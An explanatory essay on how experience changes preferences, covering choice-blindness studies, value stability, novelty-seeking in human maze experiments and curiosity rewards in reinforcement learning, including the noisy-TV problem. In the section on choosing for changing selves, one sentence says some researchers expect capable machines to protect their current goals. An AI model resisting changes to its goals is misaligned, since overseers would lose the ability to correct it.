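The most useful experiments on lasting change are those that retested people later. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, had 140 people mark how far they agreed with twelve policy statements, such as a proposal for the state to take over schools from local councils. A tablet then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the other side of the scale. Half the participants only read out their supposed position, while the other half also gave reasons for it. People corrected about half of the altered answers. When they answered the same questions again about a week later, both groups had shifted towards the false answers, and those who had given reasons had shifted considerably more. A second experiment with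 232 people produced the same result.

The effect of switching faces seems to be briefer. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, cited by Strandberg and colleagues, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) found a change in people's liking for the faces soon after the switch, but not a week later. The difference may arise because someone who has just invented three good reasons for state control of schools can still find them convincing a week later, whereas there is little to remember about why one face is nicer than another.

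Even a lasting change of opinion about schools isn't necessarily a change in goals. A parent may still want a good education for her children but have talked herself into a different view of how to get it. The experiment measured opinions about policies, which are mostly means to other ends.

### How stable are deeper preferences?

Psychologists use "values" to mean broad aims that guide people in many situations, such as security, power, independence or the welfare of others. To measure whether values last, they ask the same people the same questions years apart. They can then calculate how the average changed, for example whether the whole group grew more cautious with age. They can also calculate the correlation between the earlier and later answers, which measures how far people kept their places relative to one another. If everyone becomes more cautious by the same amount, the average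 changes but the correlation is perfect.

*Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) followed nearly 4,000 New Zealanders for three years and found that how strongly people held their values, relative to one another, stayed largely the same. Strandberg and colleagues cite a study in which people's party allegiance stayed the same over almost four decades, and only a minority of their opinions on particular issues fluctuated.

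Attitudes to risk are also fairly stable, though they change with age. *Stability and Change in Risk-Taking Propensity Across the Adult Life Span* (Josef, Richter and colleagues, 2016) used up to ten years of answers from a large German survey. People who described themselves as willing to take risks tended to say the same years later, but willingness generally declined as they grew older. *Social Preferences Are Stable Over Long Periods of Time* (Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Nam, 2014) provides unusually good evidence on social preferences, such as how much people will give up for others. It measured what the same villagers in Vietnam contributed to shared projects, including a real bridge, on four occasions between 2005 and 2011. Those who gave more on one occasion tended to give more on the others.

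Measurement error makes preferences look less stable than they are, for much the same reason that it makes ratings spread apart after a choice. As a rough rule:

observed correlation = true correlation × reliability of the measure

Reliability is the correlation between two measurements taken so close together that the preference can't have changed. If a gambling task has a reliability of 0.5, people's choices ten years apart will show a correlation of only 0.5 even if their taste for risk never changes. In *Risk Preference Shares the Psychometric Structure of Major Psychological Traits* (2017), Frey, Pedroni and colleagues gave 1,507 people a long series of tests and retested 109 of them six months later. Answers to questions about risk were much more consistent than choices in gambling tasks. Since the same people took both kinds of test, the gambling choices were probably less consistent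 because the tasks are less reliable, not because people's taste for risk changed.

Powerful experiences have lasting effects, but these may be changes in belief rather than in what people want. In *Depression Babies*, Malmendier and Nagel (2011) found that Americans who had lived through poor stock-market returns were less willing to take financial risks and held fewer shares. They were also more pessimistic about future returns, which would give them a good reason to avoid shares however much they enjoyed risk.

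### Do people who seek new experience change more?

People who go abroad to study often say that it changed them. To test this, researchers need to compare them with students who stayed at home, because young adults change anyway, and to measure both groups before and after the trip, because those who leave were different to begin with.

Suppose the students who go abroad score 6.0 for openness to new experience before they leave and 6.4 when they return, while those who stay score 5.5 and then 5.7. The initial gap of 0.5 is due to selection, since it existed before anyone left. The rise of 0.2 among those who stayed is the change that comes with being a year older. Those who went abroad rose by 0.4, so the estimated effect of going abroad is the remaining 0.2, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate.

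Zimmermann and Neyer used this design in *Do We Become a Different Person When Hitting the Road?* (2013) to compare 527 German students who went abroad with 607 who didn't. Students who left for a full year were already more outgoing and more open to experience. They then became more open, more agreeable and less prone to worry, compared with those who stayed. So new experience seems to have increased openness, one of the traits that led people to seek it. But these are personality traits, and a person can become more open to experience without giving up anything she valued.

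Values seem to change less. In *Value Stability and Change During Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues (2014) followed police recruits, psychology and business students, and Polish migrants to Britain. In all three groups, people's values already suited their new lives near the start, which suggests that they had chosen those lives to match their values. The evidence that new surroundings then changed people's values was clearest among the migrants, whose surroundings had changed the most.

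Some of the change after migration may also be temporary. Lönnqvist, Jasinskaja-Lahti and Verkasalo followed people of Finnish descent who moved from Russia to Finland. *Personal Values Before and After Migration* (2011) described a shift in the migrants' values after the move, and *Rebound Effect in Personal Values* (2013) found that two years after the move those values had shifted back towards where they began. The researchers had no comparison group that stayed in Russia, but a reversal is hard to explain by ageing.

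The existing studies show that much of the difference between people who seek new lives and people who don't was there before the seekers left. They don't show that keen novelty seekers are easier to change than other people. Novelty seekers have more new experiences, and so more opportunities to change, but the same experience might affect a reluctant traveller more. To find out, researchers would have to send eager and reluctant people on the same journey, ideally choosing at random who goes.

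### Changed preferences or discovered ones?

A student who comes home from Vietnam loving fish sauce may have acquired a new preference or discovered one she already had. The economist Charles Plott defended the second interpretation in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). Under his discovered preference hypothesis, people have consistent preferences but don't fully know them at first. Their early choices are impulsive and erratic, but become steadier with practice and feedback.

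In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2020) tested how such learning would look. They invented goods, fixed how much each was worth to the participants, and gave participants only rough initial guesses of these values, so they had to learn the rest by trying the goods. Participants often reversed their choices, mostly in the early rounds, even though the underlying values never changed. They also tried fewer new goods over time, so they never corrected some of their mistakes. They kept trying goods they overrated but avoided those they underrated, and so ended up too pessimistic about the goods they avoided. The woman who gave up her noodles after a few poor plates underrates them in the same way.

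If people are discovering fixed preferences, their choices should settle down once they have enough experience, and people with similar tastes should end up making similar choices whichever goods they try first. If experience creates preferences, the order in which people try goods may permanently affect what they want, and their choices may keep shifting as long as they have new experiences. The stability of adult values fits the first explanation better, although it would also fit preferences that form early and then become hard to change.

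Some changes in preference are difficult to describe as discovery. When people smell a neutral odour repeatedly and come to find it more pleasant, they had all the information in the first sniff. Saying that they were always disposed to like it after ten sniffs doesn't explain the change, because the same could be said of any change, including one caused by a blow to the head. Discovery is a good explanation when experience supplies missing information, but when the same information produces a different response, it is simpler to say that the preference has changed.

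### Choosing to become someone else

When an experience may change what people want, they have to decide whether to have it before they know what they will want afterwards. The philosopher L. A. Paul made this problem well known in *Transformative Experience* (2014). In one of her examples, you have the chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and say they love their new lives, but that no human can understand what it is like. Her everyday example is having a first child. She argues that such an experience teaches people something they couldn't have learned any other way, and may also change what they care about most.

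This creates two difficulties for the standard theory of rational choice, in which a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. If a childless woman can't know what being a parent is like for her, she can't put a value on it. And if her preferences will change, she could judge the choice by her current preferences or by the ones she would have as a parent. She might come to love a life that she would hate with her current preferences.

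In reply to the first difficulty, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that people can treat their future enjoyment as one more unknown. A woman who learns that 70 per cent of parents like her are glad they had children can use that figure much as she would use a weather forecast. Paul objects that someone who decides something so personal from statistics about strangers is no longer living her own life. This objection has some force, but a decision based on vivid but probably mistaken imaginings doesn't seem more authentic.

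To deal with changing preferences, Pettigrew proposes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that a person should take a weighted average of what her present and other selves want. Suppose a woman now values staying at home at 8 and moving abroad at 3. If she stays, her preferences won't change. If she moves, she will come to value her life abroad at 9. With a weight of w on her later self and 1 − w on her present self, the two options are worth:

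staying = 8(1 − w) + 8w = 8

moving = 3(1 − w) + 9w = 3 + 6w

She should move only if w is greater than 5/6. If she counts both selves equally, moving is worth 6 and she should stay, even though she would have been happier abroad by her later standards. If only her present preferences count, she should refuse any change she now disapproves of. Some researchers expect capable machines to protect their goals for the same reason. The method needs a common scale for the two selves' values, and it is far from clear how anyone could check that a 9 abroad means the same as a 9 at home. It also doesn't settle the hardest question, how much a future self should count, because someone still has to choose w.

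Paul's own answer centres on curiosity. She suggests that a person can choose a transformative experience to discover what it is like and who she will become, whether or not she expects to enjoy it. A woman who moves abroad out of curiosity acts on a preference she already has, even if the move later leads her to give up others. But curiosity favours almost any unfamiliar life, including many that would go badly, so she still needs some estimate of how the new life will turn out.

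## Does novelty draw people away from a goal they have already found?

People who know how to reach a reward sometimes look at new things first, even when they know that nothing better is available. The best evidence comes from laboratory tasks in which experimenters control how much money a person can earn, how new each picture is, and whether a detour could ever earn more. Most of these tasks last a single session, so they are better for detecting distraction than lasting change.

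### A bonus for new things

Dopamine is a chemical messenger in the brain, and the cells that release it fire most strongly when a reward is better than expected. Their activity resembles the error in the learning rule. But the cells also respond to new sights and sounds that predict no reward. When experimenters played unfamiliar sounds to a cat, its dopamine cells responded for many trials.

To explain this, Kakade and Dayan (2002), in *Dopamine*, proposed that the brain may add a temporary bonus to whatever is new. The learning rule then becomes:

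new value = old value + learning rate × (reward received + novelty bonus − old value)

Suppose the woman's usual noodles bring her a reward of 10 and an untried dish would bring 8. With a novelty bonus of 3, the new dish counts as 11 the first time and seems the better choice. If the bonus halves with each meal, the dish counts as only 9.5 the second time, and the noodles seem better again. If the bonus never faded, she would keep ordering the worse dish. Kakade and Dayan warned that a bonus that fades too slowly can harm behaviour.

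Giving anything new a high starting value, which experience then corrects, has a similar effect. Programmers often use this shortcut to make machines explore.

### What a new picture is worth

Wittmann, Daw and colleagues (2008), in *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, looked for such a starting value in people. Fifteen volunteers lay in a brain scanner and chose repeatedly among four landscape photographs. Each photograph had its own fixed chance of paying £1, about one in three on average, which volunteers could learn only by choosing it. The experimenters occasionally replaced one photograph with another.

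Before the scan, the volunteers had seen half the photographs eight times each, without learning anything about their payoffs. New photographs therefore had no higher average payoff than familiar ones, and their payoffs were no more uncertain. If the volunteers still preferred new photographs, novelty had to be the reason.

The researchers fitted two versions of a learning model to the choices. One gave every photograph the same starting value, and the other, which fitted better, allowed new and familiar photographs to start at different values. On average, people acted as if a new photograph were worth 41 pence and a familiar one 37 pence. This novelty bonus of about 4 pence varied a lot between people, and some preferred the familiar photographs.

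A bonus of this kind doesn't last. At a learning rate of 0.2, each choice would remove a fifth of what remained, so after ten choices the 4 pence would shrink to less than half a penny.

The scans showed activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region that responds when rewards differ from expectations. Activity there followed the ordinary prediction error, and activity in an overlapping area followed the extra error from the novelty bonus. People whose choices revealed a larger bonus had stronger bonus-related activity. This fits Kakade and Dayan's proposal, but Wittmann and colleagues acknowledge that brain scans can't show that the activity caused the choices, or that dopamine cells produced it. Novelty can also affect simpler actions. In *Stimulus Novelty Energizes Actions in the Absence of Explicit Reward* (Koster, Seow and colleagues, 2016), people pressed a button about 14 milliseconds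 sooner after a new picture than after a familiar one.

### Finding a goal and going back to it

The volunteers in the scanner could never be sure which photograph was best, so they always had some reason to try another. *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021) used a task with a definite goal. Twelve people had to find the shortest way to a goal picture through a kind of maze made of pictures. Clicking one of four disks below each picture brought up the next. Seven pictures formed a path to the goal, and three others were traps where it was easy to go round in circles.

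Someone who clicked at random would have needed about 10,000 clicks to reach the goal. The participants needed 118 on average the first time, although nothing showed them whether they were getting closer. Novelty was a useful guide because the traps soon became familiar while the pictures near the goal stayed new. A model in which people seek seldom-seen pictures predicted 51 per cent of participants' choices during this first search. The best model in which people seek surprise predicted 46 per cent, and guessing would have got 25 per cent right.

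After finding the goal, people returned to it in fewer than 20 clicks, so novelty no longer delayed them much. Xu and colleagues suggest that people store two values for each action, one for the reward it leads to and one for the novelty, so they can quickly switch between following one and following the other. They also predicted that people who had found one goal but expected a better one would keep exploring, and might spend a long time in any part of the maze that was rich in novelty.

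### Fifty pictures in random order

The same laboratory then built such a maze for *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The maze had 61 pictures, or "states", three of which were goals worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. Six pictures formed a path to the goals. At each of these six, one of three disks led onwards, another led to one of two traps, and the third usually did nothing.

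At the fourth picture, however, the third disk led into a region of 50 more pictures. There, two disks always led to another of the 50 at random, and the remaining disk led back to the fourth picture. A person could see new pictures in this region for a long time without getting closer to a goal. Machine-learning researchers call the attraction of such places the noisy-TV problem.

Participants knew that there were three goals and what each was worth. They had to reach any goal five times, and they earned its value each time. The experimenters arranged the last step so that two of the goals came up only about once in a hundred million tries. In practice, each participant kept finding the same goal, however much they searched. Whether that goal was worth 2, 3 or 4 francs was random. Of the 57 people in the analysis, 21 found the 2-franc goal, 19 the 3-franc goal and 17 the 4-franc goal.

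During the first search, people learned to avoid the traps and moved towards the random region. From the first half of that search to the second, the share of time they spent in traps fell by about 14 percentage points, and the share in the random region rose by about as much.

In the second to fifth searches, when everyone had already found a goal, people whose goal was worth less made more clicks before returning to it and spent a larger share of their time in the random region. The preprint of the study, *Even if suboptimal, novelty drives human exploration* (2022), reports both correlations as about −0.5, so the value of the goal accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation between people in each measure.

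In the 2-franc group, searches didn't get shorter with practice. The data were 3.7 times as likely if search length had no trend as if it had one, which is moderate evidence from 21 people. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept exploring the random region, although they knew they had already found the most valuable goal.

The researchers excluded four people who made more than three times their group's average number of clicks in the later searches, on the grounds that they weren't paying attention. Three of the four were in the 4-franc group. If they were instead absorbed in the pictures, the published figures understate how much people explored with nothing to gain and overstate the difference between the groups.

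### Did people simply not know the way back?

Participants could also have made many clicks because they were lost. To check for this, the experimenters asked participants at the end to draw the connections between pictures on a sheet. At least 75 per cent of participants drew each link on the way from the traps to the sixth picture, and 30 of the 57 drew that whole route correctly.

The sheet also included one picture from the random region and one that had never appeared in the maze. Twenty-eight per cent of participants correctly joined the fourth picture to the one from the random region, and nobody joined it to the one from outside the maze. Half of those who drew the correct link had never made that jump, so they must have worked out that the fourth picture led to the region as a whole.

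The three groups' scores also suggest that ignorance of the route was not the main reason people wandered. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect map, the 2-franc group averaged about 0.56 and the 4-franc group about 0.44. The people who wandered most drew the best maps, perhaps because they had seen more of the maze. People were tested only at the end, so some may still have been unsure of the way during the second search. But if uncertainty had been the main cause of the wandering, the 2-franc group's searches should have become shorter as people learned the route.

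### Was it novelty, surprise or information?

People could have had several reasons for going into the random region. The researchers compared models that sought novelty, surprise or information gain, along with one that had no internal reward and simply started out optimistic about untried actions. The first three use different quantities:

- Novelty is −log(the share of all pictures seen so far that were this picture).
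- Surprise is −log(the probability of this picture, given the last picture and the disk clicked).
- Information gain is the change in the estimated probabilities after seeing what the click led to.

Suppose a woman has spent half her time in the random region. Each of its 50 pictures then makes up about 1 per cent of what she has seen, which gives a novelty of 4.6 (using natural logarithms). The eight ordinary pictures make up about 6 per cent each, with a novelty of 2.8. Even if she spent all her time in the region, each picture there would make up 2 per cent and still have a novelty of 3.9. The region stays attractive because it has too many pictures for any of them to become common.

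Surprise also persists, because a random jump to one of 50 pictures has a surprise of 3.9 however often she makes it. But a surprise-seeker gets nothing from a step whose result it already knows, whereas a novelty-seeker will take a perfectly predictable step if it leads to a picture it has seldom seen. Information gain fades, because after enough jumps she knows that the results are random and another jump teaches her almost nothing. An agent that seeks information gain therefore loses interest in the region.

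The researchers fitted each model to two thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. Novelty explained the choices best, both overall and within each of the three groups, and information gain came second overall. The team had also simulated how pure seekers of each kind would behave, before there were any data, and presented the predictions in a conference poster, *Novelty drives human exploration even when it is suboptimal* (2023). The persistence of the 2-franc group most resembled that of the simulated novelty-seekers.

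This is good evidence for novelty over the rival models tested, but not proof that people carry out these calculations. The novelty model has 27 adjustable parameters, and it predicted a little over 40 per cent of choices in the first search and over 60 per cent in the fifth, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Modirshanechi and colleagues treat it more as a summary of the data than as a theory of how people think. All the models with an internal reward kept the value of money separate from the value of novelty, so the comparison couldn't test whether people do.

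### When people leave noise alone

Another experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022), 55 people played with three cartoon characters that hid behind a hedge. Players guessed where the character would reappear, earned nothing for being right, and could switch characters whenever they liked. One character's positions were so noisy that players never got better at predicting them.

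The researchers measured learning progress by how much a model learner's error shrank from one guess to the next, so a drop from 10 centimetres to 7 counted as progress of 3. People tended to stay with the same character when progress was high, and an increase of one standard deviation lowered the odds of switching by about 12 per cent. Novelty had no reliable effect on when people left, but it strongly affected which character they chose next, though this effect weakened as the game went on. The progress they could expect to make also strongly affected that choice. Afterwards, people said they liked the noisiest character least.

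In the maze, randomness kept producing pictures that people had seldom seen. In the hedge game, the noisy character always looked the same and only its position changed, so it soon stopped being new but remained unpredictable. The two results are compatible if people like seeing new things but dislike unpredictability they can't master. People also had different goals in the two tasks.

| Study | What people could earn | What was new or random | What best explained their exploring |
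|---|---|---|---|
| Wittmann and colleagues | £1 wins, of which they kept a fifth | Photographs they had not seen before | A small bonus for new photographs |
| Xu and colleagues | No better goal to look for after the first | Seldom-seen pictures, with no randomness | Novelty, mainly before they found the goal |
| Modirshanechi and colleagues | 2, 3 or 4 francs each time they reached a goal | Fifty pictures in random order | Novelty, which persisted after they found a goal |
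| Poli and colleagues | Nothing for correct guesses | Positions of three characters | Learning progress, and novelty when choosing what to try next |

### Hoping for more money

Modirshanechi and colleagues attribute the differences between their groups to "reward optimism", the expectation of finding something better than one already has. A person with a 2-franc goal knows that a 4-franc goal exists and can reasonably look for it. On this account, optimism determines how much people explore, and novelty determines where.

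Optimism doesn't explain everything, however. At the start of the second search, finding the 4-franc goal could have earned someone in the 2-franc group an extra 2 francs in each of four searches, or 8 francs in all. By the fifth search, it could have earned them only 2 francs more, and all the earlier exploring had turned up nothing. The value of information had fallen steeply, yet the group searched for just as long. For the 4-franc group, the value of information was zero from the second search onwards, yet some of them kept exploring. An attraction to novelty would explain the behaviour in both groups.

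The groups may also have differed because people who find 2 francs have less to gain from going back, as well as more to hope for from looking elsewhere. The experiment can't separate these two effects without another group who found 2 francs and knew that it was the most they could get.

Participants still seemed to want money. All 57 kept returning to the goal until they had reached it five times, and they went back sooner when it was worth more. If they had stopped caring about money, they should have returned to a 2-franc goal as soon as to a 4-franc one.

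The participants were distracted and lost time. Each click involved two waits of between 0.7 and 1.7 seconds, so a direct run of six clicks took about 15 seconds and a search of 100 clicks took about four minutes. They lost no money, because someone with the 4-franc goal earned 20 francs however long she searched. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare this to scrolling through videos when there are more rewarding things to do. If each click had cost a few centimes, people might have gone straight to the goal or paid to keep looking. To test whether what people wanted had changed, the experimenters would have had to bring them back another day, remove the random region, and see whether they still worked as hard for the same money.

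## How do curiosity rewards work in machines, and how do they distract them?

The people in the maze arrived with a liking for new pictures. Machines usually have such a drive because programmers build it in, and they do so mainly because many tasks give almost no feedback. A robot that earns a point only at the exit of a maze can wander for days without learning anything, since every route it tries scores zero. A curiosity reward gives it something to learn from on the way. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the usual arrangement as:

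total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

The programmer sets the weight β. With β at 0.1, a bonus of 5 for an unfamiliar room adds 0.5 to the total. Designs calculate the bonus differently, so what makes it fade also differs.

### Counting visits

The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has been somewhere:

bonus = b/√n

The bonus for each visit is b/√n, where b is the size of the first bonus and n is the number of visits so far, including this one. When the agent enters a room for the fourth time, it raises its count from 3 to 4. If b is 1, it receives 1/√4 = 0.5 and updates its stored value for the room. The bonus was 1 on the first visit and will be 0.1 on the hundredth. It shrinks as the agent keeps returning to a place, whether or not the agent has learned anything there.

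Exact counts are of little use in a video game because the same screen rarely appears twice. If a clock in the corner changes with every frame, every screen has a count of 1 and the bonus never fades. Designers therefore use approximate counts, treating similar screens as the same.

### Rewarding mistakes

In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for its own prediction errors. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, give the formula as:

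reward = distance between the predicted observation and the actual one

The agent needs a world model, a network that predicts what it will observe after each action. Its curiosity reward is the size of the prediction error. If the model predicts a brightness of 4 and the agent then sees 7, the reward is 3. The reward fades as the model learns, so once training moves the prediction to 6, the same event earns only 1. But if the brightness is 0 or 10 at random, the best possible prediction is 5, so the error is always 5 and the reward never fades.

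In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues reduced this problem by measuring errors only in features of the scene that the agent can influence. Such an agent can ignore leaves blowing in the wind, but it can still get stuck on randomness that it triggers itself, for example by pressing a button.

Random network distillation, which Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, doesn't involve predicting the future at all. It uses two networks. The first has random settings that never change, and it turns each picture into a set of numbers. The second learns to copy the first one's output:

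reward = (output of the first network − output of the second)²

Suppose the first network outputs 0.8 for a picture and the second outputs 0.3. The agent's reward is the squared difference, 0.25. After training, the second network outputs 0.7, so the reward for the same picture falls to 0.01. The first network's outputs are arbitrary, but they are always the same for the same picture, so the second network can learn them. A large error suggests that the second network has had little training on similar pictures. The reward fades for any picture the agent sees often, even one that appears unpredictably, but it can stay high if the pictures never repeat.

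### Rewarding improvement

Later in 1991, Schmidhuber suggested rewarding the agent for getting better at predicting:

reward = error before training − error after training

In the brightness example, the error fell from 3 to 1, so the agent earns 2 for learning progress. It can make no more progress if its prediction is perfect, or if the brightness is random and the model already predicts 5. In principle, this reward fades both for things the agent has learned and for things it can't learn.

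Progress is hard to measure, however. Suppose the random brightness comes out as 10. If the model trains on that 10 and is then tested on the same 10, its error might fall from 5 to 4, and the agent would earn a point even though the model is no better at predicting future outcomes.

To find the information gain from an observation, one calculates the following for each hypothesis the agent is considering:

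new probability × log(new probability / old probability)

and adds up the results. Suppose an agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. It tosses the coin and gets tails. The probability that the coin is fair goes from 0.5 to 1, and the gain is 1 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. The next toss is as unpredictable as ever, but its result can't change the agent's mind, so the gain is zero. This reward also fades in both cases.

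Nobody can do this calculation exactly for a large neural network because there are too many possible settings to consider. Designers often train several networks on the same experience and use their disagreement as a substitute. When an outcome is random, the networks all end up predicting the same average, so they stop disagreeing.

### A value that outlives its novelty

When a bonus fades, the stored value it created doesn't disappear with it. Suppose novelty has raised a room's stored value to 1, the bonus has since vanished, and there is nothing else in the room. With a learning rate of 0.1, each visit removes a tenth of what is left:

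value after n more visits = 0.9ⁿ

The value falls to about 0.35 after 10 further visits and about 0.10 after 22. The value stays at 1 if the agent never goes back.

An outdated value can draw an agent away from its task. If the agent's real goal has a stored value of 0.8, the agent will prefer the empty room until its third visit, when the room's value drops to 0.73. By then it has wasted three trips, and with a learning rate of 0.01 it would waste 23. If the programmers switch learning off before the room's value has fallen, the value will stay high however often the agent finds the room empty.

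The agent is mistaken about where reward is, although a researcher who inspected these stored values might conclude that it had acquired a new goal. Unlike the woman who avoids a kitchen that has improved, an agent that overrates a place tends to go there and discover its mistake, as long as it can reach the place and is still learning.

The same mixture can make an agent seem to lose interest in its goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1 point, plus a novelty bonus of 0.5 for the first few dozen visits. The stored value rises towards 1.5 and later falls back to 1, even though the goal still earns 1 point. Burda and colleagues avoided this confusion by having their agent keep separate estimates for the game's points and the bonus. Xu and colleagues suggested that people do something similar.

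### Agents that get bored

In *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, Yu, Chang and Kanai (2018) deliberately built boredom into an agent by giving it two predictors. The first uses the agent's situation and chosen action to predict what will happen next. The second makes the same prediction without knowing the action. The paper compares the first to a child throwing a ball and the second to a dog trying to catch it. After many similar throws, the dog can guess where the ball will land. When the second predictor does nearly as well as the first, the agent's actions no longer lead to anything unexpected, and Yu and colleagues call this boredom.

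The agent's reward is the speed at which it gets bored:

reward = gap between the predictors before training − gap after training

The gap measures how far the two predictions differ, and the agent's reward is the amount by which the gap shrinks. If it shrinks from 3 to 2, the reward is 1, and if it then shrinks to 1.5, the reward is 0.5. Once the gap stops shrinking, the agent must do something different to get more reward. Yu and colleagues argue that if the gap itself were the reward, the agent would keep seeking the same few outcomes.

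Each agent explored a simulated landscape with no task, where one point pulled it in and others pushed it away. It had 30,000 steps to gather experience and learn to predict its own movements. Over 128 runs of each design, agents that moved at random tended to get trapped near the attracting point. The boredom-driven agents explored about as widely as agents rewarded for ordinary learning progress, but made more accurate predictions. A model trained on examples spread evenly over the whole landscape did about 30 per cent better still, with an error of 0.84 per cent.

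It isn't clear how much of this success was due to boredom. Another group of agents received rewards copied from the boredom-driven agents' records at the same time steps, regardless of what they themselves did. These agents also had no stored values to plan with, yet they predicted about as well as the learning-progress agents. Part of the benefit may come from getting a reward of roughly the right size at the right time. The landscape also contained no randomness, so the experiment doesn't show how such an agent would cope with noise.

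This kind of boredom differs from habituation because it doesn't fade with rest. The second predictor keeps what it has learned, so the same actions will earn just as little curiosity reward tomorrow unless later training overwrites that knowledge.

In *The Pursuit of Happiness* (2022), Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan instead made the reward depend on what the agent expected. Their agents learned from a weighted sum of three quantities: the reward received, that reward minus the expected reward, and that reward minus the level the agent aspires to. Suppose all three weights are 1 and the agent aspires to 10. A reward of 8 counts as 8 + 4 − 2 = 10 when the agent expects 4, but only 8 + 0 − 2 = 6 once it expects 8. An untried option that pays 6, when the agent expects 0, counts as 6 + 6 − 4 = 8. The agent may therefore leave the better option for the worse one. Once it expects 6 from the new option,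 that option counts as only 2, and the agent has reason to go back.

In simulations, these agents learned faster than standard ones and earned more of the actual reward in many environments, although they were less satisfied with it. Comparing their rewards with something better kept them exploring. They did poorly when their aspirations were too high or they had too many similar options.

Ady and colleagues built a small agent that becomes curious about a particular target when it visits certain places in a grid world. It heads for the target, and its curiosity is satisfied and ends when it arrives. The agent also learns to prefer the places that made it curious, and this preference lasts after the curiosity ends, just as the reader in their example grows fonder of the bookshop.

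### The noisy television

The standard example of a reward that doesn't fade is a television showing static, which gives the noisy-TV problem its name. An agent rewarded for prediction errors can earn more by watching the static than by exploring the rest of the building, because static is unpredictable. The television may already be on, or the agent may switch it on by accident with a remote control. Researchers describe the solution as distinguishing uncertainty that more experience would reduce from uncertainty that no amount of experience can reduce.

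Schmidhuber's second proposal was meant to solve this problem, but the best-known demonstration of the problem came much later. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Pathak and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments, mostly video games, with prediction error as the only reward. Many made progress in games without ever receiving the score. The researchers then put a television in a three-dimensional maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. The agent took much longer to learn to reach the end of the maze.

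Random network distillation did better and became known for its high scores in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player must do many things correctly before earning any points. But once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it kept returning to dangerous objects, for example by jumping back and forth over a rolling skull. The agent earned a bonus for rare experiences, and moments near a skull stayed rare because it seldom survived long there.

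Later work found the bonuses less useful than they had first seemed. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2020), Adrien Ali Taïga and colleagues compared several of them across Atari games, using the same learning algorithm and amount of training for each. The bonuses raised scores in Montezuma's Revenge, but in most other games they gave little or no advantage over occasionally acting at random, and in some easier games they did worse.

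### Separating noise from what can be learned

Bhaskara and Wang's grid world shows which rewards fail and why. It has 900 cells, each with a television of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in one half of the grid always shows the same picture, while each cell in the other half shows a new random picture on every visit. The agent starts on the boundary and moves for 35,000 steps, and the researchers then measure how well its world model predicts the fixed pictures. A model that has learned nothing and guesses grey for every pixel has an error of about 7.07.

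| What the agent was rewarded for | Final error in the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation, applied to the picture | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation, applied to the position | 2.22 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 |
| Curiosity-Critic, given the true noise level | 1.74 |

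The agent rewarded for prediction errors moved to the random half within a few thousand steps, stayed there, and learned nothing useful. Random network distillation failed when its networks received the pictures, which never repeated, but worked when they received the cell's position, which did repeat. The poor result for visit counts is harder to explain, because a cell's count rises the same way in both halves.

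Bhaskara and Wang's own design subtracts the noise:

reward = current error − estimate of the error that will remain after training

A second network, the critic, learns to make this estimate. For a random picture, the current error and the estimate are both about 7, so the reward is near zero. For a learnable picture, the estimate falls as the world model improves. The critic's task is easier than the world model's because it learns only how hard each cell is to predict. Its estimates for the random cells came within 5 per cent of the true noise level after about 400 steps. In the last 5,000 steps, the agent spent 71 per cent of its time in the learnable half, compared with 43 per cent for random movement. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested the method on anything more complex than this grid.

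Hou and colleagues try to repair the measurement of learning progress. In their method, learning-progress monitoring, a second network estimates how large the world model's error would have been before its last round of training. The reward is:

expected log error before the last update − log error now

The agent calculates the current error on a new observation before training on it, so it earns no credit for memorising the latest outcome. Because of the logarithm, halving the error earns the same reward whether the error was large or small.

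In one test, a picture of a handwritten 0 always led to the same picture, while a picture of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. One method's rewards for both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. A second method, which estimates the noise and subtracts it, took about 400 steps and favoured the random digits until then. A third, which rewards pictures that differ from those in memory, kept favouring the random digits.

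Hou and colleagues also compared how much of its surroundings an agent explored with and without noise. They used a version of Mountain Car, a simple simulation of a car in a valley. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers.

| What the agent was rewarded for | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress, as monitored by Hou and colleagues | 76.5% | 67.0% |
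| Disagreement among several networks | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error in features the agent can influence | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The new method lost the least coverage when noise was added, but three other designs in the full comparison did much better without noise, covering about 90 per cent. Its lead over the disagreement method in the noisy version could be chance, because there were only five runs and its results varied widely. The results were similar in a three-dimensional maze, where the new method led in both noisy versions. The paper claims that it also explored most widely in the version without noise, but the paper's figures imply that a rival was slightly ahead, with 1,276 places visited against about 1,269.

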